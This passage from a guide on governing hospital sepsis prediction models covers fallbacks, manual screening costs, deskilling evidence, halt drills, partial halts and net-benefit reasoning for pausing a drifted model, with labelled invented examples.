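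The technical owner needs to find out how each rule treats a missing score. The software might read it as zero, reuse the last value or treat the whole condition as false. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar problem at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in a rule that reminded clinicians to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status without specifying which values should match. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the reminders stopped. A rule that requires a sepsis score above 6 could fail in the same way when there is no score.

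The hospital may also have turned off an older screening reminder when it introduced the model. If it later halts the model without turning the reminder back on, the ward will have neither.

Searching the record system's settings for the score's field name will find most of the rules and reports that use the score, but not a spreadsheet that a ward manager fills in every morning. The technical owner should ask staff on each ward how they use the score, then turn the model off in a test copy of the record system and see what changes. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined root-cause reviews from the US Veterans Affairs health system, describes orders that staff had deactivated in one part of the record but accidentally left active in others. Alerts can also interfere with each other. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and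 Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists conflicting dependencies, such as two alerts with the same trigger conditions, among the causes of malfunction.

The map of the model's dependencies will go out of date as wards find new uses for the score. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), one of the US health technology office's SAFER guides for checking the safety of hospital record systems, recommends regularly reviewing a list of the connections between computer systems, for example every six or twelve months. The hospital could review the map at the same time.

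### Comparing fallbacks

The table compares five fallbacks for a hospital with 400 inpatients. The staff times are assumptions and exclude follow-up of patients the fallback flags. A hospital should replace these times with its own measurements.

| Fallback | Staff time per day | Expected performance | Time to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule-based score, calculated by the record system | None | The hospital can measure it beforehand on past patients | Under an hour if already built and tested, otherwise weeks | Fails if its own inputs are missing |
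| Scheduled manual screening | 40 hours, for two screens at 3 minutes each | Depends on the form and on how many screens nurses complete | The next nursing round, if forms and training are ready | Nurses may skip it when they are busy |
| More frequent observations | 67 hours, for two more sets of vital signs at 5 minutes each | Shows deterioration sooner, but someone must still suspect sepsis | The next nursing round | Takes the most staff time |
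| Second reader, who reviews each patient's chart | 13 hours, for one review at 2 minutes each | Depends on the reader and on what staff have charted | Hours, or longer without a rota | Cannot see what nobody has charted |
| Earlier model version | None | Its last validation, if those conditions still hold | Minutes to hours if the vendor has kept it available | May share the current version's fault |

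The best fallback depends on why the model is off. If a software update has made the scores worse, the earlier version is an obvious replacement. It may not be much less accurate, since the shares of correct alerts from Epic's two sepsis models overlapped in the 2026 comparison. But if the model is off because the hospital has opened a cancer ward, the earlier version probably wasn't trained on such patients either.

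If the laboratory feed breaks, a hospital cannot use any automatic score that needs laboratory results. The National Early Warning Score, which hospitals in England use widely, would still work because it needs only bedside observations: breathing rate, oxygen level, whether the patient is receiving oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. A nurse can add up the points by hand. The score can rise with deterioration of any kind, so a nurse can infer from a high total that the patient may be getting sicker, but not that the cause is sepsis.

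A hospital can estimate how an automatic fallback will perform by running the older score and the model on the same year of past patients, with the same definition of sepsis, and counting the cases and false alerts from each. It can also use those counts to compare the two by net benefit when it decides how much of the model to switch off. Manual screening is harder to test this way because past records don't show what a nurse would have noticed. Trying manual screening on two wards for a week would at least show how long it takes and how many screens nurses complete.

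### What manual screening costs

Screening 400 inpatients twice a day at three minutes each takes 40 staff-hours a day, or 280 hours a week, which is the work of seven full-time nurses. A nurse with five patients would spend only 15 minutes of a 12-hour shift on it, so managers may assume that nurses will fit it in, but nurses may skip it on a busy night.

Screening only the higher-risk wards saves a lot of time. Suppose those wards hold 120 of the 400 patients, and the hospital records three new sepsis cases a day, two of them on those wards.

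| Screening plan | Staff-hours per day | Hours saved | Daily cases on screened wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, twice a day | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| Higher-risk wards only, twice a day | 12 | 28 | 2 |
| Higher-risk wards only, four times a day | 24 | 16 | 2 |
| Higher-risk wards twice a day, other wards once | 26 | 14 | 3 |

Screening the other 280 patients twice a day takes nurses 28 hours and gives them a chance to catch one more case. By comparison, staff using the original Epic model had to evaluate eight patients for each case they found, which takes two hours at 15 minutes per patient. Manual screening takes more time because nurses have to check everyone, while the software does the first check for them. The last plan in the table is a reasonable compromise because every ward still gets a check.

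These totals exclude follow-up. If 10% of patients screen positive each day and each needs a 15-minute evaluation, nurses spend another 10 hours a day on evaluations. That replaces about nine hours they would have spent answering the model's alerts at the usual alert rate of 9.4%.

Manual screening also finds patients later. With two screens a day, a patient who develops a fever at a random time waits an average of six hours for the next one. The Epic model rescored patients every 15 minutes, but it could use only what staff had charted. If nurses take vital signs every four hours, a new fever goes uncharted for an average of two hours even with the model on. Losing the model therefore adds about four hours to the average wait. Screening four times a day would cut the added wait to about one hour, but covering every patient would take 80 staff-hours.

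### Whether clinicians lose skill

The published accounts of Michigan's pause do not report how patients fared while the alerts were off. Studies of other kinds of digital support give some idea of what a hospital might expect, including whether staff get worse at tasks that software has helped them with.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A physician's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centers in Poland introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on or off.

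*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI software in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). The researchers suspect that endoscopists had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it.

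This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so other changes could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, seasonal variation and different patients as possibilities. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centers did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this, but they had no data on how long endoscopists spent looking, so they could not check whether busier endoscopists had hurried.

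Another figure from the study makes loss of skill a less certain explanation. In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. A change in patients or workload could lower the second-period rates both with and without the software. Loss of skill could lower both only if the software did not make up for it. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, per examination in both periods.

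A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations at three clinics. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

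| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes odds up to 24% lower than before, which corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. In the inexperienced group, three endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

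The Norwegian design is closer to what happens when a hospital halts a model because the software went away completely, while the Polish endoscopists kept switching between days with and without it. Neither study provides a figure that a hospital could apply to sepsis. An endoscopist without the software still spends the examination looking for growths, but a nurse whose ward dropped manual screening three years ago may not be looking for sepsis until a patient is obviously ill. When a sepsis model is halted, the lost routine is probably a bigger problem than lost skill, and nurses hired since the model arrived may never have learned the routine.

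A hospital can maintain its manual screening routine by practicing it. If every ward screened its patients by hand one day a month, the 400-patient hospital would spend 40 staff-hours on each practice day. The practice would also show whether the three-minute estimate is realistic.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

The failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital show how long a missing alert can go unnoticed. The faulty lead-testing rule produced no reminders for most of 850 days. Wright and colleagues compared the actual number of reminders with the number they expected, and estimated that 176,708 failed to appear, or about 208 a day. The number of children affected was probably much lower, because the software could repeat a reminder several times in one visit.

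Another rule reminded clinicians to check the thyroid function of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 someone changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099 but did not update the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so reminders continued for them but not for new patients. The total fell so gradually that the hospital discovered the fault only in February 2013, when one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. By then an estimated 9,774 reminders, or 29% of those expected, had not been sent.

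Faults that produced too many alerts were discovered much faster. After a software upgrade, the system generated about 1.24 million alerts, compared with the 381,000 the researchers would have expected. It suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Users complained at once, and the hospital fixed the fault within days. A database fault that caused 69,592 unnecessary suggestions of drugs such as aspirin also drew complaints almost immediately, but the hospital took several weeks to find the cause.

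The same researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, physicians who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction in their decision-support systems, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. The sample was small and not representative. The hospital had also written its own record system, unlike most hospitals. However, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organizations and record systems.

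None of those figures measures harm to patients. In one example from the Veterans Affairs reviews, a clinician had set the software to send notifications only for abnormal tests, but the system had no cutoff for "abnormal" for one laboratory test. The software sent no notification, and the clinician missed an abnormal result.

In a deliberate halt, unlike these cases, at least the people who ordered it know that the alerts are off. Nurses also see sepsis alerts more often than a pediatrician sees a particular reminder, so they might notice sooner that they have stopped. But they would not notice within a shift. At an alert rate of 9.4%, a hospital with 400 patients on 20 equal wards has about two alerts per ward per day. If alerts arrive independently, a ward will have none in 39% of 12-hour shifts even when the model is working. A nurse coming back from vacation cannot tell a quiet shift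 from a halted model unless the hospital makes the difference visible.

### Borrowing from downtime plans

Hospitals already prepare for downtime, when the whole record system is out. The ONC guide lists medication errors, unavailable images, late follow-up of tests and cancelled procedures among the documented hazards, but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Halting a model would probably cause less harm, since staff can still order drugs and read results, but they may not notice it as readily as an outage.

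Much of the planning for downtime also applies when a model is switched off. ONC's guide recommends a written policy that specifies when to declare a downtime, who leads the clinical and technical response, and how to notify everyone. The policy should also set a time for activating the backup system, ideally within the first two hours of an unplanned outage. Each clinical unit should have a paper copy of the policy, and staff should have a short reference card. The guide also recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year.

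The *Hospital Downtime Operations Checklist* from ASPR TRACIE, a US government service for health emergency planning, is about large cyberattacks, but some of its advice applies here. It recommends posting instructions where staff can easily find them and giving out cards for manual tasks such as taking vital signs. Hospitals can also move staff from quieter services to help watch patients, which would be one way to find the 12 hours a day for screening the higher-risk wards.

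The card for a halted sepsis model needs to list only the screening times, the signs to look for, the number to call about a patient who screens positive, and the name of the order set that the alert used to open.

Other parts of a downtime plan are of little use in a model halt. Wards don't need eight hours' supply of paper order forms when the ordering software works, or a read-only copy of the record when staff can open the record itself. More importantly, a downtime plan depends on staff knowing that something is wrong. In a model halt, nurses can chart and order as usual, and nothing prompts them to take out the card.

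The guide's closest advice is for a failed connection between two systems. ONC suggests a notice on the login page, or an alert in the record when the software fails to retrieve data. A login notice alone is too easy to click past. The hospital should put a notice where each patient's score normally appears, such as "Sepsis score off since 02:40. Screen at 08:00 and 20:00." Staff could mistake a blank space or a dash for a low score. The nursing supervisor should also telephone each ward, because the fault that stopped the model may also affect notices in the record.

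The downtime plan should say that the model's alerts stay hidden after an outage until the technical owner confirms that the inputs are complete. Staff may take hours to enter the observations they wrote on paper, and ONC cautions that a badly handled restart can lose data in transit without warning users. A model that restarts at once may therefore score patients on incomplete data.

### A drill for the page, the switch and the fallback

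The quarterly night call in the sample delegation tests whether someone answers. At least once a year, a full drill should also test whether the analyst can hide the alerts and whether nurses can find sick patients without them. The drill can use one ward of 20 patients, with the model in silent mode. An observer who can see the stored scores calls the ward immediately if a patient's score crosses the alert threshold, so patients keep the model's protection during the drill.

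The nursing supervisor should know about the drill in advance and be able to cancel it if the ward is in trouble. Before the drill, the restart group should also approve turning the alerts back on afterward. Otherwise, a drill meant to last one shift could leave the ward without alerts for days.

**ILLUSTRATIVE: Halt drill for the sepsis model, one ward**

| Part | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Page | A nurse calls the switchboard at night and requests a halt | The on-call physician or deputy answers within 30 minutes |
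| Decision | The caller describes a written stop trigger | The physician orders a pause without asking for committee approval and sets a review within 24 hours |
| Switch | The analyst hides the alerts and scores on this ward | They disappear within 30 minutes, the software keeps storing scores, and other wards see no change |
| Notice | The observer asks each nurse about the model, then repeats the question after the shift change | Every nurse knows that the model is off and when to screen |
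| Dependencies | The technical owner opens each item on the map | No list or rule uses an old score, and each prepared substitute works |
| Fallback | Nurses screen all 20 patients and read ten invented cases, five of them with signs of sepsis | They finish the patients within two hours and escalate all five sepsis cases |
| Return | The analyst restores the alerts | An invented patient in the test system sets off an alert, and the ward's scores are current |

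No study has validated these criteria. The notice test deserves the most attention, because a ward that passes every other test may still have an agency nurse on the next shift who doesn't know the model has been switched off.

A pass on one ward is weak evidence about the whole hospital. Even if nurses screen all 20 patients, the true rate of missed screens could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The hospital should therefore test a different ward each time and combine the results. It should also record how long each screen takes. If the average is five minutes instead of three, screening all 400 patients twice a day would take 67 staff-hours a day, and the hospital may have to narrow the fallback before it is needed.

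## Choosing between a full halt, a partial halt and continued use

A hospital with a working fallback can do without its model for a night, but it may not have to switch off the whole model, because the fault may affect only one ward or come from a single update or setting. The on-call physician has to decide how much to switch off, usually before anyone knows how accurate the model still is.

### Options from a warning to a shutdown

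The table lists seven options, from mildest to strongest. Some software won't support all of them, so the technical owner should find out in advance which ones are available.

| Option | Protects against | What keeps running | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to users | Staff trusting a doubtful score | Every score and alert | Staff stop reading it, and false alerts still take up their time |
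| Withholding output for unfamiliar patients | Guesses about patients unlike those in the training data | Scores for everyone else | Staff may take a missing score for a low one |
| Excluding a unit or group | A fault that affects only some patients | The model everywhere else | The hospital may draw the boundary in the wrong place |
| Changing the threshold | Too many or too few alerts from a model that still ranks patients well | Every score, with a different set of alerts | It cannot repair a bad ranking |
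| Reverting to an earlier version | A fault that arrived with an update | Scores and alerts from the older software | The older version may have the same fault |
| Silent mode | All misleading scores and alerts | Calculation and storage of scores | Other rules may still act on the hidden scores |
| Full shutdown | The same, plus software that disrupts the record system | Nothing | No one can check later how the model would have performed |

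A warning such as "Sepsis scores may have been too high since Tuesday" is useful only for a few hours, while an analyst checks a suspicious change. A nurse who reads it still has to visit the patient, because she doesn't know how far to discount the score. The warning should have an expiry time, after which someone must remove it or choose a stronger option.

Excluding a ward is simple, but if the hospital hides alerts only on the cancer ward, they will start again for any patient who transfers to surgery. Excluding patients by diagnosis avoids this, provided someone has recorded the diagnosis. In the University of Michigan's nine-hospital comparison, the Epic model did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer. That is some reason to check the model's performance on cancer patients first, but the comparison was between hospitals, so it does not show that the model is worse for the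 cancer patients within each one.

Changing the threshold works when the scores have shifted but the sickest patients still score highest. If a charting change adds two points to everyone's score, raising the threshold from 6 to 8 restores the old alerts. If the scores no longer separate patients with sepsis from the rest, a higher threshold removes true and false alerts in about the same proportion, leaving fewer alerts that are no more accurate.

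A higher threshold can also deprive some patients of help. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarizes a study by Gallo and colleagues that compared patients just above and just below the threshold of a deterioration score. For those above it, an alert prompted a nurse and a physician to discuss the patient. The alert and discussion were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point drop in escalations of care. If that result holds elsewhere, the patients excluded by a higher threshold would have benefited.

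A hospital that reverts to an earlier version must also restore that version's alert threshold. Michigan's wards used a threshold of 6 with the original Epic model, while the second version needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases. Restoring the old software with the new threshold would suppress many of its alerts.

When drift is suspected across the whole hospital, silent mode is usually better than a full shutdown because staff can later compare the stored scores with patients' outcomes. Someone can also watch the hidden scores as they arrive, as a team of physicians at UC San Diego did before launching a sepsis model called COMPOSER (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). During a halt, one physician could do the same and telephone the wards about the clearest cases.

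Hidden scores can mislead reviewers if the fallback changes the model's inputs. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that a deterioration model called CONCERN uses the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments, because nurses tend to assess a patient more often when they are worried. If the fallback adds two rounds of observations for every patient, the model may score many of them as though their nurses were worried.

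A full halt makes sense when simply running the model does damage, for example by slowing the record system or writing scores into the wrong patients' charts.

### Withholding scores for unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, can withhold a prediction for one patient while it continues to score the others (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). The software keeps two collections of examples from its development data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. It converts a new patient's record into a short list of numbers and measures how closely the list resembles each collection. If the match is good enough at a preset confidence level, the software calculates a risk. Otherwise it marks the case "indeterminate".

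The researchers tested COMPOSER on past records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two academic medical centers. The software marked about 20% of prediction periods as indeterminate for patients without sepsis, compared with 8% for patients with it. In the median group, the software rejected every relevant period for only 1.1% of patients with sepsis, leaving them without a prediction.

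In intensive care at the second center, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. But positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. With sensitivity held at 80%, such a large drop in false alarms should have raised it much more, unless the two measures count alerts differently. COMPOSER also handles missing data differently from the simpler network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from withholding predictions.

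Withholding scores this way protects against broken inputs and unusual patients, but does much less when familiar-looking data now mean something different. For example, a patient with a viral fever may closely resemble earlier patients with bacterial sepsis, so the software will score the new patient as usual.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-scoring one. They suggest separating cases with missing data, for which a nurse could order the missing tests, from cases that are unusual for other reasons. For a ward, the simplest rule is to give every indeterminate patient the fallback screen. The researchers did not design COMPOSER for general wards, where nurses take measurements less often, so a hospital would need to check how many ward patients COMPOSER would leave without a score.

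### Comparing the model with its fallback

A hospital can use net benefit to compare these options. For every 1,000 patients,

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t),

where t is the lowest risk at which the hospital would want a nurse to respond. The fraction t / (1 − t) is called the threshold odds. If t is 10%, the odds are 1/9, so the hospital treats nine false alerts as being as bad as one missed case.

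The table applies the formula to an invented group of 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have sepsis.

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 36 | 180 | 24 | 36 − 20 = 16 |
| Manual fallback | 27 | 150 | 33 | 27 − 16.7 = 10.3 |
| Model with mild drift | 33 | 225 | 27 | 33 − 25 = 8 |
| Model with severe drift | 24 | 330 | 36 | 24 − 36.7 = −12.7 |
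| No model and no screening | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A severely drifted model does more harm than no screening. With mild drift, its net benefit is 8, which is better than no screening but worse than the 10.3 the ward could get from manual screening. A hospital should therefore compare a doubtful model with the fallback it can actually run that week, rather than with no screening. If nurses are too busy to screen, the fallback's net benefit may be much lower than 10.3, and the mildly drifted model may be the better choice.

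The result also depends on the odds, meaning how many false alerts one found case is worth. The mildly drifted model finds six more cases than manual screening but raises 75 more false alerts, so the two are equal when one case is worth 12.5 false alerts. A hospital that wants nurses to respond at a 6% risk values a case at nearly 16 false alerts. At those odds, the mildly drifted model scores 18.6 and manual screening 17.4, so the hospital should keep the model on. The governance committee should set the odds before any incident, so that nobody can change them to get the answer they want. The odds should also stay the same if someone changes the alert threshold to deal with drift, since the harm of a missed case has not changed.

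Net benefit doesn't count the time nurses spend screening patients who turn out to be negative, so it favors the manual fallback. The committee can subtract a penalty for this time. If it judges the extra work to be as harmful as missing three cases per 1,000 patients, the net benefit of manual screening falls to 7.3, and the mildly drifted model is slightly better.

### Who bears the harm

The total harm from each option can hide which people are worse off. A drifted model adds to nurses' work and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics for patients without sepsis. Halting a sound model mostly harms patients whose sepsis only the model would have caught in time.

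If a patient dies of sepsis during a pause, the family and the hospital can trace the missing alert to one physician's order, while a death after a misleadingly low score is harder to connect to anyone's decision to leave the model on. The risk of personal blame makes it tempting to leave the model on, which is another reason to protect staff who pause it in good faith.

A partial halt is often the best choice when the failure affects one group. The table uses an invented example of a mildly drifted model and 1,000 patients, 200 of them on cancer wards.

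| Patients | Net benefit with the drifted model | Net benefit with manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer wards: 200 patients, 20 cases | 10 true, 115 false: −2.8 | 8 true, 40 false: 3.6 |
| Other wards: 800 patients, 40 cases | 23 true, 110 false: 10.8 | 19 true, 110 false: 6.8 |
| All 1,000 patients | 33 true, 225 false: 8 | 27 true, 150 false: 10.3 |

The bottom row supports a full halt, but the model still beats manual screening outside the cancer wards. Halting it only on the cancer wards raises the total to 14.3, close to the 16 for a sound model, and nurses have to screen only 200 patients by hand.

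This is difficult to establish in small groups. If the model catches 10 of 20 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. In this example, the false alerts are stronger evidence because the difference between 115 and 40 is too large to be due to chance. The hospital should also choose the important groups in advance, since the model will appear to perform badly in some small groups by chance.

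Excluding people by ward or diagnosis is easier to defend than excluding them by race or sex. If a model fails for Black patients, hiding only their scores would stop the misleading output but leave them with a different standard of care. The hospital would need to show that the fallback serves them at least as well. If it can't, it may be better to put everyone on the same fallback while someone repairs the model.

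### Deciding before accuracy is known

The calculations so far assume that the hospital has counted true and false alerts. On the first night, the on-call physician probably has only an alarm from a monitoring chart and a few complaints. The physician can use a simpler form of the earlier rule for ordering a pause. If a wrong pause and a wrong delay would last equally long, the physician should pause when

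q > c / (c + h).

Here q is the probability that the model has drifted, h is the harm per day from running a drifted model instead of the fallback, and c is the loss per day from running the fallback instead of a sound model.

If h is 2 and c is 1, the threshold for pausing the model is a 1/3 chance of drift. The physician should therefore pause it at a 40% chance, even though it is probably sound.

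A weak fallback raises the bar for pausing because it makes a needless pause more harmful and a justified one less useful. Suppose the night shift is short of nurses and the fallback does 0.5 less good per day. Then c rises to 1.5, h falls to 1.5, and the bar rises to 50%. If the fallback does 1 less good per day, the bar is 67%. If it does 2 less, it is no better than the drifted model and the physician has no reason to pause.

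A hospital can estimate c and h from net benefit. In the invented example, c is 16 − 10.3, or 5.7. For severe drift, h is 10.3 + 12.7, or 23, and for mild drift it is 2.3. The table shows how the threshold changes with the fallback.

| Fallback | Its net benefit | Bar for suspected severe drift | Bar for suspected mild drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual screening as planned | 10.3 | 20% | 71% |
| Half as good | 5.2 | 38% | Don't pause |
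| None | 0 | 56% | Don't pause |

A physician who doesn't know which kind of drift to suspect can weight the model's net benefit in each case by the probability of that case, then compare the average with the net benefit of the fallback. A small chance of severe drift can lower this average more than a large chance of mild drift. Suppose the chances are 60% that the model is sound, 30% that it has drifted mildly and 10% that it has drifted severely. Its expected net benefit is 10.7, slightly better than manual screening. If the chance of severe drift rises to 20% and the chance that the model is sound falls to 50%, the expected net benefit drops to 7.9 and the physician should pause the model.

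The same rule favors narrow pauses. If the suspected fault could affect only one ward with a tenth of the patients, pausing the model there avoids all of the harm with a tenth of the loss a full halt would cause. With h at 2 and c at 0.1, this pause is justified if the probability of a fault is above about 5%.

These figures are rough, and the best starting point for estimating q is the hospital's own history. If 5 of the last 20 reviews of a trigger found a real fault, the physician can start at 25% and adjust for what the nurses report. The committee should choose c and h in advance and print the resulting threshold in the physician's instructions.

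### Whether the alerts help patients

The loss from a needless pause, c, depends on whether the alerts improve care. An alert adds little if clinicians have already acted.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original Epic model for this problem on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each hospitalization, they found when the patient met the criteria for sepsis and when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the criteria. They then took the model's highest score before each of these two times and counted the patient as flagged if it was at least 6.

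The last column of the table gives the net benefit per 1,000 hospitalizations at odds of 1/9, calculated here from the published percentages.

| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Approximate net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% | 79% | 16% | 16 |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 62% | 38% | 8% | −5 |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 47% | 20% | 5% | −11 |

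Among patients flagged before clinicians had acted, 5% had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so picking the same number of patients at random would have found about as many cases. Even at a 6% risk threshold, which tolerates more false alarms, the net benefit would be about −2. If the hospital turned this model off, some patients would lose an early warning, but staff could use the time they now spend on its alerts for other checks and probably do at least as well.

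An order doesn't prove that a clinician suspected sepsis. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of the hospitalizations, and physicians also order it for other reasons. When the researchers used only antibiotics and fluids to mark the start of treatment, the area under the curve was still just 55%. Early prediction is also hard for any model. A simple comparison model that didn't use clinicians' orders fell from 60% to 51%, so the Epic model's use of those orders probably explains only part of its drop. The study covers one medical center and a version of the model that Epic has since replaced.

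A late alert can still help if it speeds up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomized project with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. In one group, a sepsis flag in the record also sent an automatic notice to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group, compared with 3.0 in the other, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. The project tested the flag and the notice together, so the pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the improvement. A hospital with a similar arrangement should have nurses call the pharmacist directly while the model is off.

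COMPOSER's deployment offers more direct, though far from conclusive, evidence that an alert can save lives. Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments at UC San Diego, before and after nurses began receiving the alerts in December 2022. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% in the five months after it. A difference that small could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. But the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that 11.4% would have died without the alerts, which implies a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives saved.

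More than half of that reduction comes from the predicted rise. A rise is plausible because the five months included a winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse, but no department went without the alerts for comparison. The drop in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Faster treatment could explain a benefit, since patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose the option to notify a physician immediately. If the alerts did save an estimated 22 lives in 145 days, pausing them needlessly for a week would lead to about one more death.

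Randomized trials of sepsis alerts in general are less encouraging. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven trials with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. If 10% of patients would die without alerts, that range runs from nearly four fewer deaths per 100 patients to between one and two more. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients received them an average of five minutes sooner with alerts. The researchers rated the evidence as weak.

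Their search ended before a much larger trial in Saudi Arabia was published. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025) switched alerts from silent to visible on 45 wards, a few at a time in random order. The death rates with and without visible alerts were almost the same, at 3.1% and 3.2%, and a benefit appeared only after statistical adjustment. Some adjustment was necessary because the trial ran through the pandemic and more wards had visible alerts in the later months. The alerts used a simple bedside score rather than machine learning. If the benefit is real, it strengthens the case for keeping a rule-based score ready as a fallback.

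*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) found that alerts from machine-learning models made no measurable difference in four pediatric emergency departments. With the alerts on, 39.0% of children with suspected sepsis got antibiotics and fluids within an hour, compared with 38.9% when they were off. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on shock. Clinicians said the alerts felt valuable, and the departments were still using them six months later. Staff are therefore likely to object to losing a model even if it has not improved care.

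The best recent evidence for a large benefit comes from a randomized trial of CONCERN, the model that uses nurses' charting. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In units with the model, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others. At those rates, a hospital that admits 50 patients a day to such units would have one more death every five days without the model. A 42% relative reduction is surprisingly large for a warning system, so a second trial would be valuable. Until then, a hospital that uses CONCERN much as the trial did should set c high and prefer a partial halt where it can.

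Better predictions don't guarantee better care. ReachMD describes a randomized emergency department trial of a score that predicted deaths better than physicians' intuition. Admissions, length of stay and transfers to intensive care were similar whether or not physicians saw the score, although the trial was too small to be conclusive for most outcomes. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a study in Korea, found that after the system was introduced, patients with an alert got stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

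The fallback's benefit is uncertain too. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review of the bedside score that many hospitals would fall back on, found weak evidence that it reduces deaths. The apparent benefit came from before-and-after studies with no control group, while better-controlled studies showed no improvement. A hospital that assumes its fallback works will pause the model too readily, so it should count the cases found with the fallback each time the fallback is used.

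## Carrying out and documenting a halt

Even after a hospital has decided who may pause a model and how care will continue, several people must act in the right order to carry out the pause, and some of them will be busy or asleep. The invented case below follows a pause from the first complaint to a working fallback, in a hospital with 400 inpatients on 20 wards and the posts listed in the sample delegation.

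### A new analyzer on a Friday evening

At about 18:00 on a Friday, the laboratory moves its lactate tests to a new analyzer. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and the sepsis model treats a high level as a warning sign. Nobody has checked the change against the model's list of validated conditions.

Two analyzers rarely agree exactly. *Comparison of point‐of‐care and central laboratory analyzers* found that the i-STAT gave lower lactate readings than another analyzer, mainly above 8 mmol/L. A difference like that would probably add few alerts, because patients with lactate that high tend to score high anyway. The invented hospital has a worse problem because its old analyzer reported lactate in millimoles per liter and the new one uses milligrams per deciliter, which makes every number about nine times larger. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine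 Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists differing units among the particular difficulties of laboratory data.

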